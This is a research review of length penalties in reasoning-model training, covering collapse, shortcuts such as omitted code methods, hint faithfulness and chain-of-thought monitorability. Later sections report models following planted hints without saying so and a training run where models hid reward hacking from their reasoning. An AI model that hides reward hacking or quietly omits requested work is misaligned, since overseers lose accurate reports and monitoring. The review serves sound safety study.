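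$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. Arora and Zanette found that accuracy fell sharply when they included the division, so they left it out.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) argues that penalizing the length of wrong answers is even more dangerous. Suppose four attempts at a question are all wrong and use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. If only correctness is rewarded, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing. If there is also a penalty proportional to length, they score +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty's weight is 0.01 or 0.3. The model therefore learns to fail in fewer tokens. If that makes it fail more often, more questions will have only wrong attempts, and the pressure to shorten answers will grow. When a model solves a problem 20% of the time, all the attempts in a group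 of 16 fail 2.8% of the time.

The formula caps these scores at about 3.9 in a group of 16, so they can't grow without limit as the lengths become more alike, contrary to what Lee and colleagues say. But the scores don't shrink either, so a spread of ten tokens counts as much as a spread of 10,000.

To test the argument, they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a fixed bonus for short correct answers and various penalties on wrong ones.

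| Weight on the length of wrong answers | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

By their count, all eight reward designs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six other designs. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because one of the two runs with no length signal on wrong answers also collapsed. If half of such runs collapse, all three penalized runs in the table would collapse by chance one time in eight.

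The printed formulas also conflict with the explanation. For the three penalized runs in the table, the formula deducts more from *short* wrong answers, which should encourage longer ones. Another collapsed design gives every wrong answer −1, regardless of length. The clearest example of a collapse is a run that deducted up to 0.3 from every answer in proportion to its length. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 86.8% at step 400 but had fallen to 68.0% by step 1,200, when answers averaged 561 tokens. The arithmetic gives a good reason not to penalize the length of wrong answers, but these experiments don't establish how often such a penalty causes a collapse.

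Lee and colleagues' method gives a bonus for short correct answers, but length doesn't affect the reward for wrong ones. It raises the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points. The resulting model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model, but its accuracy on the hardest level fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

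### Data and optimization

The choice of training problems can also cause a collapse. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used about 200,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on the 1.5B distilled R1 model. Correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens received a reward of 1, and everything else received 0. In the first stage of training, output fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. In the second, length stayed roughly level while accuracy changed or recovered. An evaluation that stops early may therefore overstate the damage to accuracy.

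They split the problems into those the model solved more than half the time and the rest. Training only on the harder group made output collapse and accuracy fall. One symptom was that the model stopped double-checking its answers. Training only on the easier group was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on all the problems.

Wu, Xu and colleagues attribute skipped work to the shortage of correct answers on hard problems. GRPO makes this worse because it gives more weight to rare successes. If a rare success is short because the model guessed or skipped a check, training strongly reinforces that behaviour. Raising the number of attempts sampled per question from 8 to 24 helped, shortening output faster and improving accuracy on maths, though it made little difference on code.

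They also tried leaving some attempts out of training instead of scoring them 0. When they left out all the wrong answers, the only remaining contrast was between short and long correct answers. The model learned to favor short answers, and its reasoning collapsed. This is consistent with the advice against penalizing the length of wrong answers, because Arora and Zanette's reward still counts a wrong answer against the model, regardless of its length.

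Leaving out only the long correct answers, instead of penalizing them, gave higher accuracy and somewhat longer output. The best balance came from stopping every attempt at 4,000 tokens during training, as Hou and colleagues do, instead of letting attempts run to 16,000 and scoring the long ones 0. Training on attempts from slightly older versions of the model sped up learning, but it also made the output more random and let its length drift upwards again, so Wu, Xu and colleagues recommend using attempts from the current version.

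Their results also depended on the test's token limit. The Kimi reward did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens but stagnated or collapsed with 32,000. A developer who tests only under a tight limit could think a model has improved when it has lost its ability to solve hard problems.

### Harder and unfamiliar tasks

Some of the clearest losses appear on problems harder than those in the main test. Lee and colleagues' stable run, with no penalty on wrong answers, lost only 4.4 points on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench and from 30% to 10% on AIME 2025, or from nine problems to three. Their adaptive method matched the original model on OlympiadBench and solved two more AIME problems, so large cuts in reasoning length don't always bring such losses.

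A model can also solve fewer different problems without losing average accuracy. Wu, Xu and colleagues applied their recommended recipe to six Qwen3 models, and average accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady or rose for all of them. But the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell for three of the larger models. The 30B model's average stayed at 60.8%, while the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. That is a difference of only two problems, and the other two models each lost one.

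Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide the best evidence on unfamiliar tasks. They trained three models to be brief using only competition maths, then tested the models on MMLU-Redux, which covers a wide range of academic subjects.

| Model | No training | Hard limit | Relative reward | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 86% | 87% | 75% to 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 86% | 85% | 79% to 84% |
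| Olmo3-7B | 81% | 80% | 77% | 65% to 70% |

The hard limit and the relative reward shortened reasoning by 44% to 81% but lowered scores by 1 to 4 points. On MATH-500, which is closer to the training data, the same models scored between 2 points lower and 4 points higher. The shorter reasoning evidently carries over to other subjects, where it lowers scores slightly more.

Training with a stated target did much worse, with losses of 3 to 16 points. On MATH-500, Olmo3-7B scored 90% with 1,467 tokens after training with the relative reward, but 67% with 1,422 tokens after training with a stated target. The second model used less than half of its 3,000-token target. Since the two models used almost the same number of tokens, the method of shortening can matter far more than the final length.

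### Counting spelling errors and rewriting code

Accuracy scores show that a model has got worse but not which work it skipped. In early 2026, two researchers looked for skipped work directly by training Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a version of Arora and Zanette's reward, then giving it tasks that require tedious attention to detail.

In one task, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single mistake, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, the model instead considered each paragraph as a whole and concluded that there were no errors.

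The model used this approach from the start of the trace, so the training had changed its approach to the task as well as its wording. Asking it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method, so it could still do the careful work but had become less likely to do it unprompted.

The drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the maths training itself may have contributed to the drop.

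The other task was to rewrite code. The model received a class, a block of code containing several functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it, and return the complete result. The researchers tested their most concise model, which had 60 further training steps at $\alpha = 0.6$. Its success rate dropped sharply on two problems. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped near where the old method had been, leaving out the methods that came after it.

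None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance recovered fully. They interpreted this as mild laziness, in which the model makes all the important changes and omits only text it would have copied word for word. This suggests that the model could still find the necessary edits. But the task asked for the complete code, and anyone who replaced the original class with the model's version would lose working methods.

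The reward probably encouraged this omission directly, because it penalized the length of both the reasoning and the final answer. Penalizing only the length of the reasoning would remove the incentive to shorten the code, but it might not prevent shortcuts like the one in the spelling task.

A language model that read the traces could not tell that code would be missing. In a separate test, however, the length penalty made models more likely to acknowledge relying on a planted hint. The researchers also compared how models trained with and without the penalty answered 100 real user requests, and found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information.

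These tests used one small model, one text with one spelling mistake, and a few coding problems. The researchers examined the two coding problems with the largest drops. The tests show that a length penalty can produce shortcuts outside the training domain, but not how common such shortcuts are or whether they occur in larger models.

### Length rewards in developers' models

Several developers have disclosed using length rewards, and their designs address some of these problems. Kimi k1.5 was an early example. The South Korean company Naver used Aggarwal and Welleck's method, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). Naver trained the model for about 300 steps to match stated budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, then for about 100 steps with a variant that encourages it to stay under the budget when it can.

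*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only as an output approaches the maximum length. For correct answers, its strength depends on the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{penalty strength} \propto s^{\gamma}$$

where $s$ is the success rate for the question and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a question that the model solves 25% of the time gets a quarter of the full penalty, which leaves more room for reasoning on hard problems. Wrong answers get a penalty with a fixed strength. Lee and colleagues' argument would count against that, but here it affects only outputs near the maximum, so it puts no pressure on wrong answers that are already short.

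The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that infers what a user wants and writes a query. Its developers rejected a uniform penalty on reasoning length because a short trace may mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A long trace may be repetitive or may contain an inference that the query depends on. They also rejected exact length targets, because a model can reach the target by repeating itself. With a fixed penalty and no separate requirement for quality, continued training eventually removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to write well-grounded queries without it.

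### What this implies for selecting training traces

Shortest rejection sampling, which keeps the shortest correct trace for each question, resembles Arora and Zanette's reward. Both compare attempts at the same question, accept only correct answers and favour the shortest. Because both judge correctness by the final answer, they favour a trace that skipped a check and happened to be right over one that included it.

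Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of traces and does not penalize longer ones, whereas each round of shortening in reinforcement learning starts from the result of the last. Reinforcement learning also keeps checking whether the answers are right, while fine-tuning on fixed traces continues even if the student model's accuracy is falling.

A single round of selecting short traces should avoid the kind of collapse that Lee and colleagues describe, because the selected traces can't get shorter during training and fine-tuning doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. This is an inference, not an experimental result. By the same reasoning, a developer who repeatedly trains a model on its own shortest answers would recreate some of the danger. Training on selected traces could also produce the shortcuts seen in the spelling and coding tasks, since an answer check on maths problems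 would not detect them, but those tests did not include a model trained this way.

Direct comparisons provide no evidence that selecting short responses is safer than reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette also fine-tuned their 7B model on the shortest correct of eight responses to each question. Its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%, with responses averaging 5,604 tokens, while none of their reinforcement-learning runs scored below 51.3%. The original model scored 41.0% when its responses were cut off at 8,000 tokens. The same kind of selection did almost no harm in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, but it also shortened responses much less.

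Arora and Zanette did not fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly chosen correct responses, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the damage. They also chose a learning rate that noticeably shortened output, and about 700 of the 3,200 questions dropped out because they had no usable correct response. Those questions were presumably among the hardest, so losing them would have left the model with fewer examples of the long reasoning that AIME problems need.

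## Does rewarding brevity hide what drove the answer?

A short trace can leave out something important even when the answer is right. Developers read traces, or have another model read them, to learn why a model answered as it did. Suppose a model chooses an option because the user seemed to favour it. One sentence in the trace may mention this, but the model could give the same answer without writing it. A reward for brevity would then be slightly higher if the model left the sentence out.

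### Two measurements and a planted hint

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested for this with 150 medical exam questions. One question describes a 15-year-old who takes sertraline and haloperidol and develops rigid muscles and a temperature of 39.1°C after surgery. The correct answer is B, dantrolene. The researchers added a hint that doctors most often diagnose this as D, cyproheptadine. The hint led Qwen3-8B to choose D, and its trace included the hint as the reason. The hint also led a version trained to be brief to choose D, but that version's trace contained only a clinical argument.

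Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from behaviour. The simplest method is a hint test. Researchers give a model each question with and without a hint, select the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, and count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a broader measure. If a trace gives the real reason for an answer, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a trace that chooses D because doctors usually do suggests that the model would choose C if the hint named C. The researchers showed other language models a question and the model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without the trace and then with it. The faithfulness score is

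$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{none}}}{1 - a_{\text{none}}}$$

where $a_{\text{trace}}$ and $a_{\text{none}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the trace. For the original Olmo3-7B model, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it. The trace therefore supplied 13.7 of the 35.8 points that were available, for a score of 38.4%.

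Monitorability is narrower. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In the medical test, the property is whether the hint influenced the answer. An individual case can be ambiguous, because a model might have chosen D anyway. The score that Lewis-Lim and colleagues took from OpenAI's work corrects for this:

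$$\text{monitorability} = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{c}\right) \times \sqrt{n_0\, n_1}, \qquad c = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

$p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of attempts that give the hinted answer with and without the hint, so $c$ estimates the share of hinted answers that the hint caused. The monitor flags a share $f$ of the hinted answers. The last two terms account for false alarms, where $n_0$ is the share of attempts without a hint that the monitor correctly does not flag, and $n_1$ is the same share for attempts with the hint that gave another answer.

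Suppose a model chooses D in 10% of attempts without the hint and 50% with it. Then $c$ is 0.8, because the hint accounts for about four in five of the D answers given with it. If the monitor flags 60% of those D answers, its detection score is 0.75. With $n_0 = 0.95$ and $n_1 = 0.90$, the final score is 0.69. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.

A trace can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a model follows hints erratically but mentions each hint it follows, a monitor will catch the influence, but a reader still can't predict the next answer.

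### Reasons to expect a loss

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and found that longer reasoning traces are "typically more monitorable". Monitors that read the traces also did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. A developer could therefore replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at high effort and get similar capability that is easier to monitor, though this would take more computation.

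These results support the worry about brevity but don't test it. OpenAI lengthened traces by raising the reasoning effort of models it had already trained, whereas a length penalty changes the model itself. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline, but this is a prediction. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little.

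Follow-up questions may recover some of what a short trace omits. OpenAI asked models such questions, including whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Giving the monitor the models' reasoning from these follow-ups improved its predictions, especially for models at low effort. The follow-up answers alone helped less than the reasoning behind them. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

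The most direct early evidence came from Arora and Zanette, who gave their length-penalized models questions with planted hints, such as one attributed to a Stanford professor. They counted a trace as faithful if it contained keywords like "Stanford" and "professor", and found that faithfulness fell.

### The dispute over the hint test

By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* had found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer in its hint tests. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI compared the same models at different effort settings, while Anthropic compared traces that happened to differ in length. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has to justify the answer some other way, which may take more words. As with accuracy, the correlation between length and faithfulness doesn't show what happens when training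 shortens the traces.

The two researchers who ran the spelling and coding tests also examined this question, giving 5,000 of MMLU's multiple-choice academic questions to models trained with different length penalties. A language model judged the traces under a stricter definition of faithfulness than Arora and Zanette's. A trace counted as faithful only if the model used the hint in it as a reason for the answer. If the model noted the professor's opinion, resolved to reason independently, and then gave the professor's answer anyway, the trace did not count.

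By this measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the length penalty in the models Arora and Zanette trained and in two others, Qwen3-4B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B. When the researchers went back to counting mentions, they reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from how faithfulness is defined, probably because brevity training removed many remarks in which a model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it.

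The stricter definition is closer to faithfulness, because the trace misdescribes the decision when a model mentions a hint, claims to ignore it and then follows it. But even a mention of a dismissed hint would alert a monitor to a possible influence, so losing these mentions could make monitoring harder.

Even among traces of similar length, those from models with stronger penalties were more often faithful, so shorter traces explain only part of the increase. For the strongest penalty, the change in length alone accounted for about 41% of the increase, and the researchers could not explain the rest. They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input, wording the question both ways to offset any tendency to answer yes. When its original trace had mentioned the hint, the length-penalized model was more likely to report relying on it, even when the researchers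 gave it a trace written by the original model.

Moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end changed the results considerably. The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer, although a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes switch by chance. Such a switch would look unfaithful because the model would have no reason to mention the hint. If length penalties make answers less consistent, this flaw should lower measured faithfulness, which makes the increase harder to dismiss.

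### Shorter reasoning and less predictable answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues published the broadest comparison in October 2026. They used the same three models and the same brevity training as in their MMLU-Redux test. Each model was trained in five settings, for 15 in all: the hard limit, the relative reward, and stated targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

The faithfulness test used seven tasks unrelated to the training. In six, the model predicted something about a person from a short description, such as whether a patient had diabetes. In the seventh, it chose which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The related questions were similar real cases from the same dataset, such as a second patient identical to the first except for a higher genetic risk. The table gives the faithfulness score, followed by consistency, the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's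 most common answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8%, 90.9% | 32.7%, 89.1% | 38.4%, 91.9% |
| Hard limit | 29.6%, 91.3% | 29.0%, 87.9% | 38.5%, 91.5% |
| Relative reward | 33.1%, 90.9% | 23.0%, 84.9% | 29.7%, 88.8% |
| Stated target, 512 | 30.6%, 89.4% | 24.6%, 88.0% | 21.5%, 84.7% |
| Stated target, 1,000 | 26.4%, 89.3% | 24.3%, 87.1% | 21.3%, 84.4% |
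| Stated target, 3,000 | 25.3%, 87.8% | 26.4%, 86.2% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The largest drops were for Olmo3-7B with a stated target, where the score roughly halved. But the relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its faithfulness score by 3.3 points. The hard limit shortened traces by 42% for Qwen3-8B and 29% for Olmo3-7B without reducing faithfulness in either model.

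Length by itself explains little of the change in faithfulness. When given a target length, the same trained Qwen3-8B model was less faithful at 3,000 tokens than at 512. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but at only 0.46 with the change in length.

A model's consistency limits how well anyone can predict its answers. If a model gives the same answer to a question 60% of the time, even a perfect reader can't be right more than 60% of the time on average. Some of the 0.87 correlation is therefore built into the measure.

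Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show that a trace can become less faithful while still giving the same reason. The original model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a stated target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose as closely. Consistency on this task fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

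On other tasks, training made the models more consistent. Qwen3-4B's consistency in predicting the results of a bank's marketing campaign rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85% with a stated target, and its faithfulness score rose by about 20 points.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated how much of each drop in faithfulness came from the lower ceiling. The share was more than half in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, reaching 80% for Qwen3-4B with the relative reward. For the same model with stated targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, it was only 24% and 28%. Inconsistency was therefore the main cause in most of these settings, but some traces did become less informative.

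Most of the information loss occurred in pairs of cases that received different answers. The original models' traces were already misleading on these pairs, lowering the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second, but its trace for the first patient set genetic risk aside and named glucose as the deciding factor. All three predictors that read this trace wrongly predicted no for the second patient, while all three that had not read it were right. In 10 of the 15 settings, brevity training lowered accuracy on pairs with different answers by another 3 to 8 points.

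The comparison was with the original models, not with models trained on the same problems without pressure on length, so some of the inconsistency may come from the further training on maths.

### Monitoring after heavy compression

Monitorability declined less. In the first of two tests, the models received information about users' views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history, and then helped those users with decisions. The researchers checked whether a monitor could tell that a model had adjusted its answer to suit the user. No trained model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though some traces were 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

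The results on the medical questions were less reassuring. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 with a stated target of 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In that setting, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that gave the hinted answer, compared with 6% for the original model. The share of cases in which Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint as agreeing with a clinical argument, instead of as the reason for its answer, rose from 11% to 37%.

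Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability depended on how much training had shortened a model's traces, not on their final length. After training with the hard limit and a target of 512 tokens, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B, but its monitorability was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Across all settings, the correlation between compression and loss of monitorability was 0.68. The largest drops all came from one reward at its smallest budget, and that reward also lowered accuracy the most, so it is hard to separate the effect of compression from the effect of the reward.

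Training may also increase the number of influenced answers a monitor has to catch. None of the models became clearly more inclined to agree with users, but several became more susceptible to the medical hints. The claim about what doctors usually diagnose raised the probability of the hinted answer by 25 percentage points for the original Olmo3-7B and by 39 points after training with the relative reward. If a monitor caught the same share of influenced answers as before, it would miss more of them in total.

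Earlier studies disagreed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' review, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that monitorability would fall and observed this in toy tasks. All of this evidence comes from small models or simple tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to include long tasks in which a model uses tools and may have a hidden objective, but even 32B models could not complete them reliably enough to test.

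### Pressure on length and pressure on content

A length penalty applies equally to a sentence about a hint and any other sentence of the same length. Suppose the lengths of the correct attempts at a question have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha = 0.4$, adding a 20-token sentence then lowers the reward by at most 0.001. If training has reduced the standard deviation to 100 tokens, the same sentence lowers the reward by up to 0.02. The pressure to drop any one sentence is therefore weak at first and stronger after heavy compression, which fits the pattern in the medical test.

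The experiments may understate this pressure because the models trained only on maths problems with no planted hints. The length penalty never acted on a sentence that acknowledged a hint, so any drop in such acknowledgements had to carry over from the maths training. If a developer applied a length penalty to tasks where users express preferences, it would act directly on sentences that acknowledge those preferences.

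A penalty on content is different, because the model can avoid it by leaving out the sentence that triggers it. Google found an example by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

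If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked hacking by counting the related words would have concluded that hacking was becoming much rarer.

In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a similar finding by Baker and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to hide their intent when training penalized signs of reward hacking in the trace. They place brevity training between penalizing such signs and rewarding only the final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the trace.

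None of the length experiments found a consistent loss of this kind. A developer who wants shorter traces therefore has reason to base the penalty on length alone and to avoid rewards that depend on what the reasoning contains. Using a model to grade traces for conciseness can introduce such a reward if the model also marks down irrelevant remarks, since it may treat a sentence about the user's opinion as irrelevant to a maths or medical question.

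### Training on pruned traces

The studies so far used reinforcement learning, but the concern also applies to supervised fine-tuning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It fine-tuned models on their own correct traces to try to make their reasoning both more faithful and more efficient.

Their method first has a language model map which earlier steps logically support each step of a trace. Steps that lead to the answer are on the path, and the rest are off it. The researchers then measure how much each step's probability depends on the steps before it, and calculate two shares of that dependence:

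- The unfaithful share is dependence on earlier steps that don't logically support the current one. If it is high, the model is relying on something that the trace doesn't present as a reason.
- The inefficient share is dependence that belongs to off-path steps.

A hint test suggests that the first measure works. Liu and colleagues gave a 30B Qwen3 model the answer it had originally reached, told it that an expert considered that answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithful share for the final answer then rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2.

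Neither measure had a consistent relationship with correctness, so keeping only correct traces doesn't select for faithful or efficient reasoning. The researchers tried two changes to ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces. To improve efficiency, they deleted the off-path steps before training. To improve faithfulness, they changed the training objective to

$$(1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{all}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{support}}$$

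where $p_{\text{all}}$ is the probability of the trace when the model sees all the earlier steps, and $p_{\text{support}}$ is its probability when the model sees only the steps that support each new one. The second term trains the model to write steps that follow from their stated reasons. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH, with gaps where the main comparison gives no figure.

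| Training | Unfaithful share | Inefficient share | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 13.3% | 75.7% | 654 |
| Correct traces | 19.8% | 16.8% | 78.2% | 641 |
| With the faithfulness objective | 19.7% | | 78.5% | |
| With off-path steps deleted | | 10.0% | 78.2% | 611 |
| With both changes | 18.3% | 11.8% | 78.8% | 616 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces raised accuracy and slightly shortened the traces, but it made the reasoning less faithful and less efficient by these measures. Deleting off-path steps clearly improved efficiency and saved some tokens without lowering accuracy. The faithfulness objective alone barely changed the unfaithful share. Combining the two changes lowered that share by 1.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, less than twice the standard error of the difference, and left it higher than before any training.

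The result is encouraging for pruning, since removing steps that didn't contribute to the answer did not visibly reduce faithfulness. But Liu and colleagues used conventional models, whose traces averaged about 650 tokens on MATH, far shorter than a reasoning model's. They also edited traces instead of choosing between whole ones. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a student trained on a teacher's shortest correct traces would be less likely to acknowledge a hint than one trained on randomly chosen correct traces.

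## How to select training traces when length is one of the signals

Length is a reasonable way to compare traces for the same question and a poor way to decide which questions a student model sees. A developer can build a selection procedure around that distinction:

1. Choose questions mainly for difficulty.
2. Have one teacher answer each question at least eight times, and check the answers.
3. Remove loops and extreme outliers, comparing each trace only with others for the same question.
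4. Prefer traces with fewer abandoned attempts, keep useful checks, and let length break ties.
5. Confirm that the hard questions have survived, and sample again for any that dropped out.

Each step has some experimental support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

### Why these steps, in this order

The first step is to choose questions by difficulty, because changing the questions usually affected students' scores more than changing which answers they trained on. The length of a conventional model's responses can help estimate difficulty, as it did in OpenThoughts' question filter. The teacher's success rate on each question measures difficulty more directly, and the sampling in the next step provides it.

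How many traces to sample depends on that success rate. If a teacher solves a question with probability $q$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts include at least one correct trace is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

as Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, point out. Eight attempts almost always suffice for a question that the teacher solves half the time. At a 5% success rate, eight attempts yield a correct trace only 34% of the time, and 32 attempts raise that to 81%. It makes sense to start with eight attempts everywhere and spend the rest of the budget on the questions with few successes.

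Checking only the final answer is least reliable on hard questions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this with grade-school problems whose reasoning a program can verify. The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at a reasoning depth of 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Developers who keep only correct answers should also inspect the reasoning on hard questions.

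Traces that loop should be removed before any finer comparison, and counting repetitions finds most of them. *JT-DA* (2025), which describes a model for analysing tables, sets the limit at 20 repetitions. Later training may not stop a model from looping once it has learned to. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4's reasoning model looped about as often after a light round of reinforcement learning as before it.

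The formula behind SEER's cutoff can also identify length outliers among the traces for a single question. A cautious version discards a correct trace if it is more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) longer than the median correct trace for that question. With fewer than about five correct traces, the median is unreliable and it is best not to apply the rule.

Unusually short traces are worth checking rather than removing automatically, since they may be elegant or may have skipped something. In *DRP* (2025), a 7B reasoning model's score on MATH-500 rose from 92.4% to 93.0% after training on traces that GPT-4o had pruned step by step to about 330 tokens. When the model was instead trained on solutions that GPT-4o wrote directly in about 186 tokens, which often left out critical steps, it scored 88.6%.

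A developer can compare the remaining traces by their failed-step fraction, the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Feng and colleagues calculate this fraction from diagrams that also show which steps don't follow from any earlier step, which could help to find missing justifications. Diagramming every trace takes a lot of work, and counting branching words, as Li, Xi and colleagues did, is an easier substitute. Keeping only the half of their R1 traces with the lowest share of branching steps raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while keeping the other half lowered it to 56.2%. They ranked traces across questions, so using the count to compare traces for the same question is an extrapolation.

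Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's results suggest keeping traces that backtrack early and then move forward, and avoiding those that still change course near the end, even if the answer is right. Checks that test a result, such as substituting it back into the problem, are worth keeping on questions where the teacher often fails, because there are more errors to catch.

Finally, the developer should compare the success rates of the questions before and after filtering. If hard questions have disappeared, the simplest remedy is to sample more. Another is DART, a method from Aichberger and colleagues that takes a failed trace, finds an early step where the model was uncertain, and prompts the model to try a different approach from there. On problems the model had failed at its first attempt, DART recovered 37% more than independent sampling did with the same number of traces.

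DART can produce unfaithful traces. The model sees the correct answer while it writes the new step and is instructed not to reveal it, so the trace can hide the answer's influence. DART also works without the answer, recovering 158 problems on MATH-500, compared with 170 when it used the answer and 148 when the model just resampled the step.

### Three questions with eight traces each

Suppose a teacher produces these (invented) traces, with lengths in tokens:

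| Question | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900; 1,400; 1,600; 1,900; 2,100; 2,600; 9,800 | 3,500 |
| Medium | 2,200; 5,000; 5,600; 6,400; 7,800 | 7,000; 9,000; 12,500 |
| Hard | 14,000; 17,000 | 11,000; 15,500; 19,000; 21,000; 24,000; 32,000 |

A global cutoff of one MAD above the median is computed from all 14 correct traces together. Their median length is 3,800 tokens and the MAD is 2,300, so the cutoff is 6,100 tokens. It removes both correct traces for the hard question.

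Selecting the shortest correct trace for each question keeps all three questions, with traces of 900, 2,200 and 14,000 tokens. But if the 2,200-token trace for the medium question tries two small cases and then correctly guesses the general formula, the answer check can't detect the guess.

The full procedure removes the easy question's 9,800-token trace because it keeps repeating one paragraph before reaching an answer. That trace is also far above the question's outlier limit of 3,400 tokens (a median of 1,900 plus three MADs of 500). The procedure keeps the 900-token trace because it is complete and abandons no line of reasoning.

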